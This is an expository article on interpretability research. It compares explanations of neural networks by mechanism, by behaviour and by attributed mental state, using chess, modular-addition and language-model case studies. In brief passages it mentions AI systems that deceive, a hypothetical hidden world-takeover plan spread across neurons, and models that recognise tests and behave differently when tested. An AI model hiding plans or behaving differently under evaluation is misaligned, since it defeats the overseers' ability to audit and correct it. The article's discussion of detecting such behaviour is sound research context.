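# What interpretability of neural networks should explain: mechanisms, behaviour or mental states

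## What an explanation of a neural network can be about

Interpretability means explaining what a trained neural network does in terms a person can understand. Researchers in this young field disagree about what they are trying to explain. Some describe the computation inside a network, some describe how its outputs depend on its inputs, and some look for beliefs, goals and similar states that one might ascribe to it.

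A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Numbers representing the input, such as the pixels of an image or the pieces on a chessboard, enter the first layer. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. The weights stay fixed once training is over. The numbers the network computes from them for a particular input are its activations. To set the weights during training, a program compares the network's output with a target, slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have brought the two closer, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. Nobody writes rules into the network or labels the finished weights, so a person can see every number and still not know how the network works.

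A language model is a network trained to predict text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, uses a network of the same general design, a transformer, with the 64 squares of the board in place of tokens. The network outputs a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the game's result. The full program combines the network with a search through possible continuations, but the network plays well without the search, and interpretability researchers mostly study it alone.

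### Targets and methods

The target of an explanation is what it explains, which can be a mechanism, a pattern of behaviour or an attributed mental state. The method is how a researcher arrives at the explanation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) mainly divides methods that look inside a network into those that observe and those that intervene.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off a network's activations. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how McGrath and colleagues trained probes on AlphaZero, a chess network that had never learned from human games. They could read off the "bishop pair" (a player's having both bishops) most clearly from the middle to late layers, and only late in training. Because a probe only observes activations, its success doesn't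 show whether the network uses the information. To find that out, researchers use interventions, in which they change activations or weights and see how the output changes.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A feature is a property that the activations encode. Researchers work out what each feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. *Chessformer* (2026) applies a closely related tool to a chess network and reports features for forks and pins, which activate most strongly on the squares where the tactic takes place.

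None of these methods determines what an explanation is about. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, used probes to read the state of the board from its activations, and then altered the activations so that they encoded a white tile in place of a black one. The network's moves changed to fit the altered board. A researcher interested in mechanisms can take this as a finding about how the network stores the board. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) takes it as support for the further claim that the network has a propositional attitude, a state like believing, directed at the proposition that there is a black tile on e4.

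### One queen move, explained three ways

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined a position in which White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela's network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a different queen move. A program that draws moves from these probabilities will play the checkmate a little more than one time in four. An explanation could address why it ever plays the checkmate and why it doesn't always do so.

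An explanation can describe the mechanism, meaning the parts of the network, what they do, and how they work together to produce the move. The mate works because White's bishop on d3 guards h7 and a black knight stops the rook on f7 from defending the pawn there. Lin and colleagues broke the network's layers down into features and found some related to both facts. Three features carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7, and cutting that link lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.75% to 23.35%. Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation onto h7, as though the rook did defend the pawn, the probability fell to 9.32%. Oddly, switching off the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, raised the probability to 90.6%.

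An explanation of this kind lets us say what the output depends on and predict what will happen if some part changes. However, its links vary in strength. Lin and colleagues trace the influence of the g2 pawn through a feature for queen exchanges and another for checks by an enemy rook or queen. Suppressing the queen-exchange feature raised the probability of the mating move by 3.62 percentage points, and shifting the check feature to another square lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by about three points. Both effects are small compared with the jump of more than 60 points that the explanation is supposed to cover.

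A mechanism found in one chess position may work differently in another. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) showed that, in certain positions, Leela's network represents future moves of the best line and that its choice of move depends on these representations. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can look ahead up to seven moves, but that this behaviour varies greatly with the position.

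Another answer stays with behaviour and treats the move as one case of a pattern across positions. Removing the g2 pawn from the board, with the network unchanged, raises the mating move to 91.7%. This is almost the same result as switching off the internal feature, and the experiment needs no access to the weights. To study a wider pattern, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles that another Leela network gets wrong. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. This would be useful to someone preparing to play against it. The figures do not give the network's error rate on puzzles in general, because the researchers chose positions where the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

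When the network plays a quiet move instead of a mate in these puzzles, the move alone doesn't show whether it never found the mate or found it and dropped it. Sandmann and colleagues could distinguish these cases only by reading the network's move preferences from its intermediate layers. They found that look-ahead worked normally, but late layers shifted towards safe play. When they adjusted the activations to counter this preference for safety, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

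Chess players would explain the move in yet another way, by saying that the program wants to win but holds back because it expects trouble around its own king. Chalmers imagines a "thought log", an automatic record of a system's attitudes over time. In his toy entry, the system has the goal of winning, judges with a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal, and plays it. Such an explanation gives the purpose of a move. It also applies to positions nobody has analysed, since a player who wants to win and sees a checkmate will play it.

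Here that prediction mostly fails, and to explain the failure in the same terms, one has to say either that the network has not noticed the mate or that it wants safety more than victory. In 97.0% of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected, the network forecast a better result after the correct move than after the move it chose. This makes it hard to choose between the two explanations, because the network could be said to "expect" either what its forecast implies or what its choice of move implies. Describing the network as wanting and expecting things does not settle which is right, or what in the network, if anything, would make the description true. Such descriptions are also hard to avoid. After reporting their interventions, Lin and colleagues themselves describe the network as in a state of "strategic complacency".

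### Chalmers's classification

Chalmers arranges the varieties of interpretability as a tree, first split into behavioural interpretability, which analyses a network's inputs and outputs, and mechanistic interpretability, which analyses what happens inside it. Within the mechanistic branch, algorithmic work studies the procedure the network carries out, often by looking for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together perform an identifiable computation. Representational work studies what the network's internal states stand for.

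Representational work divides further into conceptual and propositional interpretability. Conceptual interpretability looks for concepts, such as *rook* or *defended square*. Propositional interpretability looks for attitudes to whole propositions, such as the judgement that a rook defends h7. The concepts alone would not show whether the network takes h7 to be defended or undefended, and even the full proposition could be something it takes to be true or something it is trying to bring about. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one traditional way to draw this last distinction, by computational role. On this view, a sentence in the head counts as a belief if the system processes it in the way it processes beliefs. Philosophers speak of such sentences as being in a "belief-box" or a "desire-box". Chalmers holds that propositional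 attitudes will be as central to understanding AI systems as they are to understanding people.

Chalmers acknowledges in a note that the tree's categories overlap, since some work on representations never examines a network's internals. His example is the use of representation theorems from decision theory. These theorems show that if an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, one can assign it probabilities and utilities (numerical degrees of belief and desire) that fit those choices. One could try this on a chess network using only a record of its choices, and the result would be both representational and behavioural. The overlap arises because the top of the tree sorts research by its evidence, while the lower branches sort it by what the researcher hopes to find. Attributed mental states are therefore better treated as a separate target, which a researcher may study through either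 behaviour or internals.

### Marr's three levels

Many researchers borrow a different scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why; in this case, it adds prices. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them, for example writing them in decimal notation, starting from the last digit and carrying. The implementational level covers the physical device, which could be made of gears or silicon.

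Marr's computational level includes the function that a system is supposed to compute, and the system's behaviour can fall short of it. The level therefore differs from behaviour, although He and colleagues label it "computation/behavior". In the failed chess puzzles, for example, Leela's network doesn't play the mate, even though doing so is part of its task. The network is trained to match the weights that the search it guides gives to moves, and Sandmann and colleagues found that in these positions the search would put almost all its weight on the right move.

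Mechanisms span the two lower levels, the algorithmic and the implementational, and the border between these is unclear in an artificial network. He et al. place a set of neurons that encode a sentence's subject at the implementational level, yet an artificial neuron is a number in a program that many kinds of chip could run. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, add that little can be said at the algorithmic level until someone has interpreted the network. Before that, one can only call the activations its representations and the whole calculation its algorithm, a true but useless description.

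Attributed mental states have no level of their own. In the case of an AI system that deceives, He and colleagues ask at the computational level how to define lying, at the algorithmic level how the system represents an intention to deceive, and at the implementational level which parts hold this representation. How a claim at one level can be true of a system described at another is a separate question with its own formal literature.

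### How the disagreement arose

Complaints about the word "interpretability" predate the current language models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature and found that researchers wanted interpretability for trust, hints about causes, models that would work in new conditions, useful information and fair decisions, often without saying which. He concluded that the word covered several distinct ideas. He also separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what other information we can get from it. He observed that people are often considered interpretable because they can give reasons for what they do, although nobody can inspect the algorithm their brains use.

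The word "mechanistic" entered the field as an attempt to be more definite. In 2020, most interpretability research was on image recognition, and its standard tool was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence the output. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from that work, and the word first appeared publicly in a series of posts by researchers at OpenAI. In a later definition, the group compared the task to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

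The word "mechanistic" then spread, and Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings. In the strictest, a mechanistic explanation identifies causal steps inside the network between input and output, so a probe without an intervention does not qualify. A looser meaning covers any study of a network's internals. The other two are social, with "mechanistic" referring either to the work of one particular community or to interpretability research as a whole. Many members of that community joined out of concern about the dangers of AI, and it long published on forums rather than in journals. Researchers on language had been probing networks and testing neurons for years before the community took up language models, and some of them complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. Saliency methods have meanwhile come back as part of the mechanistic toolkit. Writers disagree about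 what those methods explain. Chalmers counts saliency maps as work on representations, while Davies and Khakzar classify them as work on behaviour.

Davies and Khakzar compare this development with the history of psychology. Behaviourism, dominant in academic psychology in the 1950s, held that stimulus and response were enough to explain what people do. It could not explain how children acquire language or how people solve problems and hold things in working memory. In the 1960s, psychologists turned to mental representations and information processing, a shift known as the "cognitive revolution". Davies and Khakzar see most deep learning research as still behaviourist in this sense. They hope interpretability will bring about a similar shift, though they regard explanations of behaviour and of inner workings as complementary.

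The comparison with cognitive psychology fits the change in what is explained better than the change in method. Cognitive psychologists could not observe their subjects' inner processes directly, so they inferred them largely from errors and response times. Interpretability researchers can read and alter every activation, and they sometimes use that access to explain behaviour. In class activation mapping, for example, they use an image-recognition network's internal activations to work out which parts of a picture led to its answer.

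## The case for explaining internal mechanisms

People who want to explain mechanisms hold that we understand a network when we can say what its parts do and how they work together to produce its behaviour. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding in practical terms in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review written with researchers from across the field. Someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. Sharkey and colleagues want to know how a network solves a whole class of problems, whereas earlier researchers mostly asked why it had made one particular decision.

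An explanation of a network should cover arbitrary inputs because nobody can test the network on all of them. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and a heatmap can show that the label influenced the answer but not why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing about these neurons lets us understand the mistake and predict others like it.

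### Why start from the parts

Olah (2023) argues in *Interpretability Dreams* that researchers can easily fool themselves if they start with the question they care about, such as whether a model is lying, and search the network for an answer. Olah's reason is that a large network contains a lot of computation that correlates with any plausible hypothesis. Image models, for example, contain detectors for dogs' heads, but the layers just before such a detector already contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on one of those layers can combine them and predict dogs' heads very accurately, so a researcher may conclude that the layer contains a dog-head detector when it contains only the simpler detectors.

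Olah works from the bottom up, starting with features, weights and small circuits. If a circuit is small enough, researchers can use mathematical reasoning to check claims about what it does. He expects them to move beyond this level eventually. Programmers rarely think in machine instructions, but they can translate a program into them to settle a doubt, and he wants researchers to be able to use circuits in the same way to check larger claims about networks. He also hopes to find bigger structures, comparable to organs, once researchers understand the small ones well.

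Another reason to start from the parts is that networks often solve problems in ways people would not guess. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Someone who searched only for the concepts people use to recognise these animals would probably not look for such features.

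Supporters of the most ambitious version of this work, which aims to understand networks fully, also argue that it would help with future systems. If we know why a safety technique works on today's models, we have some chance of predicting when it will stop working, which we cannot do if we know only that it works.

### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

The idea that explaining something means finding its mechanism comes from the study of biology and neuroscience. Machamer, Darden and Craver set out an influential version in 2000, and *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies it to neural networks. In their account, a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they produce the phenomenon, from starting conditions to an end state. In the heart, the entities are chambers and valves, and the activities are contracting, opening and closing.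 The chambers and valves move blood only because they are arranged in a certain way and act in a certain order. Saying that the heart exists to pump blood gives its purpose but doesn't explain how it pumps.

Parts can have mechanisms of their own. A heart muscle contracts because of what its cells do, and those cells have parts too. Researchers stop explaining at whatever level their field treats as unproblematic, so a cardiologist needn't go down to particle physics. For an image-recognition network, Rabiza's entities include neurons, filters and layers, and his activities include operations such as applying a filter to a patch of the image. He assumes, without arguing the point at length, that these are abstractions of parts of the physical hardware, though one could object that they are only numbers in a program.

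Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter definition for the field. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the model, meaning the network itself, and leaves aside the larger system that uses it. An account of Leela's network would qualify, but an account of the network together with its search would not.
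- It is "ontic", which means that it refers to things really present in the network and doesn't rely on convenient fictions.
- It is causal and mechanistic, following the process step by step from cause to effect without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so an experiment could show it to be wrong.

The third condition is demanding. Lin and colleagues' account of Leela's queen move would not yet meet that condition, because it leaves most of the g2 pawn's effect unexplained.

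Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if, for the inputs in question, the values it predicts at each layer are also close to the activations the network computes there. A schoolchild's method of addition gives the same sums as a pocket calculator's but uses different steps, so as an explanation of the calculator it is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

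Faithfulness is not enough, because an exact copy of the network would match every activation and explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore tie understanding to compression, and argue that a good explanation uses regularities to convey the same information more briefly. The shorter version must also help a person understand, which a zip file doesn't do even though it is shorter than the original.

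### Splitting, describing and testing

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps. A researcher splits the network into parts, describes what each part does and how the parts interact, and tests the description. If the description fails, the researcher has to change either the description or the split.

The obvious way to divide a network is into the parts its designers chose, such as layers, neurons and attention heads (components of a transformer that move information from one token's position to another's). But many of these parts seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated jobs. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover the separate features. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, though, using them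 means assuming that features correspond to directions in the space of activations and that only a few are active at a time.

Researchers describe a part of a network by finding what activates it and what it affects further on, and they then need to test that description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows only that the pattern meets the first criterion. Researchers test the second by removing the information and checking that performance suffers. They test the third by inserting the pattern where the property is absent and checking that the network responds as though it were present. Li and colleagues produced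 this kind of misrepresentation when they made an Othello network play as if a black tile were white.

Kästner and Crook describe a case in which researchers went through the whole procedure. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and grouped the neurons in its first five layers by what they respond to, such as lines or colour contrasts. Some neurons seemed to detect curves. The researchers followed the weights back towards the input and found that edge filters feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors. This one-sentence description summarises a circuit of about 50,000 weights.

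The neurons might instead have been detecting a limited set of curved objects. To rule that out, the researchers showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons responded to all of them. The researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their description, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, since a wrong description would probably have failed. The result is good evidence that the described steps are enough to detect curves, though different mechanisms can sometimes produce the same behaviour. The explanation also covers only an early stage of the network, not how InceptionV1 recognises a dog.

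### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known example of a complete explanation concerns a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind of addition we use on a clock. Adding two numbers modulo *p* means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by *p*. Modulo 5, 3 + 4 gives 2, because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Nobody gave the network a method for doing this. When Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed it in 2023, they found that it used a method based on waves, which, as Sharkey and colleagues note, researchers understood only in retrospect.

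The method treats the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 as points spaced evenly around a circle. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* for a chosen whole number *k*, and the network can represent it by the point's coordinates, cos *wa* and sin *wa*. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same point, so a sum of *p* or more lands on its remainder after division by *p*.

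A network has no built-in operation for adding angles, but it can combine the coordinates. A standard identity gives the first coordinate of the sum:

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

A similar one gives the second:

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

The network then has to turn this point back into a number. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which it can also compute from coordinates:

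cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

The cosine of an angle reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. If *p* is prime and *k* is not a multiple of *p*, this happens exactly when *c* is the right answer.

We can check this by hand for *p* = 5, *k* = 1, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4. One step around the circle is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288 degrees. Their coordinates are about (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95), or about −0.81. The second gives (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95), or about 0.59. The point (−0.81, 0.59) is at 144 degrees, which is two steps and therefore the position of 2. The scores are as follows.

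| Possible answer *c* | *a* + *b* − *c* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.81 |

The right answer scores 0.69 higher than the runners-up. With a larger prime, the neighbouring points are closer together and the margin shrinks. For *p* = 101 and *k* = 1, the runners-up score 0.998. A network can fix this by adding the scores for several values of *k*, because a wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one for one value usually scores much lower for another. In our example, *k* = 2 gives the wrong answers 1 and 3 a score of −0.81, and 0 and 4 a score of 0.31. Adding these to the scores in the table gives the right answer a total of 2 and each of the others −0.5.

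This is a mechanism in the philosophers' sense. The first set of weights turns each number into coordinates, the middle of the network combines the coordinates, and the last set of weights compares the result with every possible answer. We can also use the explanation to predict that the network should lose the ability to add if we remove the waves it uses from its activations, but should still add correctly if we remove everything else.

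The network's answers would not reveal any of this, because a network that had memorised the whole addition table would give the same answers, and so would one that added normally and then subtracted *p*. But the example is about as favourable as possible, since the network is small, the task has an exact mathematical definition, and the researchers already knew the identities they needed to recognise. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. Most of what a language model does is more like telling cats from dogs than like addition.

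### How far this has got with language models

In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The circuit they found was complicated for such simple behaviour, with more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. The explanation was also incomplete, because they didn't try to explain the model's MLP layers, the layers of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention.

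Researchers have since taken two routes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given up some rigour in order to study large models. In circuit tracing, its researchers break a model's activations into features and trace how these influence one another between a particular prompt and the output. They then switch off a feature to see whether the model stops doing what they think the feature is for. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic told O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* that a model often selects words several tokens before it outputs them. So although it outputs one token at a time, the computation behind each token can take later ones into account. As with the chess positions, a mechanism traced for one prompt may not operate in others.

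In late 2025, OpenAI instead made the model easier to explain by training transformers from scratch with most of the weights forced to be zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. In these weight-sparse transformers, its researchers could explain behaviour about as complex as the "Mary" example with around half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The 2022 circuit has more than 1,500 channels, counting every channel in its heads.

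OpenAI's researchers also used a harder test. To check that a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace the activations outside it with their average values and see whether the model still does the task. The earlier work averaged over texts written for the task, which leaves a lot of helpful information in place. The OpenAI team averaged over the whole range of training text. The resulting explanations are simpler and better tested, but they are of models built for the purpose. Weight-sparse models cannot be scaled up to compete with leading systems, and neurons picked at random from them are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. Researchers hope that small, well-understood models will reveal patterns they can look for in ordinary ones.

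Recent work suggests that ordinary models may be less tangled than researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoders do, and used these neurons to trace circuits. If this holds up, researchers could often work with parts the network already has and avoid the errors that come from adding an auxiliary network such as a sparse autoencoder. People may still not be able to understand each neuron, because a circuit with few parts can have obscure ones.

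Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire who had worked on the circuits research at OpenAI, made the bolder claim that most neurons are understandable in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", published on 15 October 2026. Researchers had long cited a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped contours. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. He suggests that neurons often start by responding to one thing and come to respond to related things during training. For instance, a neuron in a language model responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself".

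In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with current AI tools, he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of those neurons. In a preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns against describing this as progress from 1.7% to 90%. The two figures concern different models and different units. Even for GPT-2 XL, finding one main meaning may be an easier standard than the one used in 2023.

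The main uncertainty is what should count as one meaning. A random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points, so a larger sample would not resolve much. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of his examples still look polysemantic. Almost any collection of inputs can fit a vague enough label. A label is more useful if it also predicts which inputs the neuron will not respond to, and the pointed-shape neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

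### Could a complete explanation be too large to understand?

Even if Cammarata is right that every neuron can be given a clear label, a list of the millions of labels in a large model would not explain how the neurons work together. Nanda imagines a neuron for pointed objects that, in combination with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Someone who read both labels would not discover the plan, even though each label was correct.

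Olah answers that features are organised, often into families whose members differ in one or two respects, such as curve detectors for different angles, or neurons in a language model that each respond to a particular word in a particular language. People can understand how a large database is structured and look up what they need, even though it has too many entries for anyone to read. Kästner and Crook reply similarly about GPT-3's 175 billion weights. They argue that patterns recur throughout a network, so there are far fewer different things to understand than there are weights, and that for many purposes people don't need to examine individual weights.

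Answering even one question about a model with certainty requires knowledge of the whole network, because a researcher has to show that nothing elsewhere in it interferes with the answer. Testing by intervention can mislead, because when researchers switch off one component, others sometimes compensate, which can make an important component look unimportant. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved towards more practical aims.

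Besides being complex, a network might use concepts that no person can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts and argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant. They state this as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and its weak form that they can understand most of it. People may need time, good explanations and tools that extend their memory to do so.

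Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly leave the task of arguing for this conjecture to others, and they haven't yet defined which kinds of intelligence it covers. One argument for it is that a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities, so a description that uses those regularities can be shorter than a list of its answers. The modular addition network shows how short such a description can be. But a short description can still require concepts we lack. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists invent new concepts all the time and that they see little reason to expect structure too strange for people ever to grasp. That is a reasonable ground for trying, but success with curves and clock arithmetic is little evidence that we can understand systems with more knowledge than we have.

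How much this objection matters depends on what we want from an explanation. We can explain CLIP's mistake about the apple without understanding the rest of CLIP. But Olah's long-term aim is to support claims that a model will never do certain things, such as lie. He suggests that a complete set of features might make this possible, because researchers could check them one by one. Even a small unexplained part of the model could contain an exception to such a claim. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that much of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

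AI systems could do much of the labelling and checking, and Cammarata already relies on them. Olah accepts that this may be necessary, but he worries that if we use AI to check whether AI is safe, we also need a reason to trust the AI doing the checking.

### Should we explain training instead?

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging and will be about how networks learn. It describes training as the motion of a network's weights under the influence of the data and the learning rule. The aim is to predict overall quantities, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. One success concerns the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. The best learning rate normally changes with the size of the network. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings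 so that it stays nearly constant, and engineers can now find it on small networks and use it on large ones.

This suggests an objection to studying finished networks. Someone who catalogues circuits without knowing why training produces them may resemble a naturalist who describes organs without knowing about evolution, a comparison Simon and colleagues make themselves. They also observe that nobody has derived several of interpretability researchers' assumptions from how networks learn. These include the assumptions that features correspond to directions, that circuits are confined to particular parts of a network, that each feature matters for only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. If one of these is false for some kind of network, a method based on it could produce neat results that misdescribe what the network does.

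The objection is a good reason to study training, and some interpretability researchers already do. Research on training and research on mechanisms also help each other. The discovery of the waves in the addition network gave theorists a definite fact to explain, and they began to work out why training on such tasks produces them. A theory that predicted when a mechanism would form would also make it easier to find.

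However, Simon and colleagues do not want learning mechanics to replace mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they accept that a theory of learning will be too low-level to explain on its own what a network's features mean. Such a theory is also meant to describe averages and leave out detail. It might show that networks trained on modular addition tend to use waves, but a researcher would still have to examine a particular network's internals to find out which waves it uses or whether it has memorised some of the answers.

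## The case for explaining input-output behaviour

A bank that scores loan applications with a neural network wants to know how reliably the scores predict repayment. An applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, and a regulator may want to know whether the score depends on where people live. These are all questions about the network's behaviour. Proponents of explaining behaviour argue that it is what matters to users, regulators and most scientists, and that researchers can study it by running the network on well-chosen inputs, without examining its internal workings.

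On this view, a mechanism matters only through the difference it makes to outputs. If two networks gave the same output for every possible input, the bank could replace one with the other and nobody would be better or worse off. An explanation also doesn't have to mention a mechanism. Doctors knew that smoking causes lung cancer long before they could say in detail how, and the knowledge was still useful. "The network refuses people on this income unless they have a guarantor" gives the conditions for a refusal, so we can use it to predict new decisions and to tell an applicant what to change.

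Some researchers study behaviour by running experiments on AI systems, much like those run on animals and people. Others take a single output and work out how much each part of the input contributed to it. Still others look for high-level regularities in what a whole system does.

### Experiments on machines

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed a field that would study AI systems roughly as ethologists study animals. One reason was that companies often keep their code and training data secret, so outsiders can observe only a system's inputs and outputs. The paper also argued that the code may be a poor guide to the output even when it is available, because what a system does depends on its surroundings. For example, trading programs can react to one another faster than any human trader, and their interactions can lead to a flash crash, a sudden collapse in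 prices that nobody intended. Someone who inspected only one of the programs could easily miss this risk.

Rahwan and colleagues organised the field around four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals. Applied to a program that chooses posts for a social media site, the questions are how it ranks the posts (mechanism), how training led it to rank them that way (development), what it does for the company that makes the company keep it (function), and which earlier designs it inherits from (evolution). The framework therefore includes mechanisms, and they call for more interpretability work to study them. But a complete account of the program's circuits would not explain why sites that maximise engagement tend to outlast those that don't.

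*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing language models with the kinds of experiment psychologists use on people. Most benchmarks measure how well a model performs, whereas these experiments are designed so that different answers point to different ways of arriving at them. In 2022, for example, Dasgupta and other researchers gave language models logic problems with the same structure but different content. The models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the content was familiar or believable. A system that used only logical form would have done equally well whatever the content, so the experimenters learned something about how the models reason without examining their activations.

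Experimenters can vary a model's training as well as its prompt. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and researchers traced this ability partly to training data in which items come in clusters and many categories are rare. Behavioural experiments also work on models whose developers don't release the weights, and do not become much harder as models grow.

Behavioural experiments are easy to get wrong, though. A model may reach the expected answer by a different route from the one being tested, so experiments need control conditions to rule out the alternatives. A wrong answer doesn't prove that an ability is missing, since people who can do arithmetic also slip up on easy sums. Many early studies copied their questions word for word from published psychology experiments, which were probably in the models' training data. Small changes of wording can also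 change a model's answers, so Hagendorff and colleagues recommend writing new questions in many versions. They are wary of asking a model about itself, because its answers to a personality questionnaire depend heavily on the prompt and may not generalise to other prompts or models.

GPT-3, a model from 2020, showed some of the biases that psychologists had found in human decision-making, but these biases had largely disappeared in later models. The later models may have been better at reasoning, or they may have seen the tests during training. Correct answers to the old questions are consistent with both explanations. New questions can distinguish between them, unless the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

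### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Experiments like these reveal patterns across many inputs. An applicant who has just been refused a loan wants an explanation of one output. Feature attribution gives each part of the input, here called a feature of the input, a number for its contribution. (These features are things like income, not properties encoded in the network's activations.)

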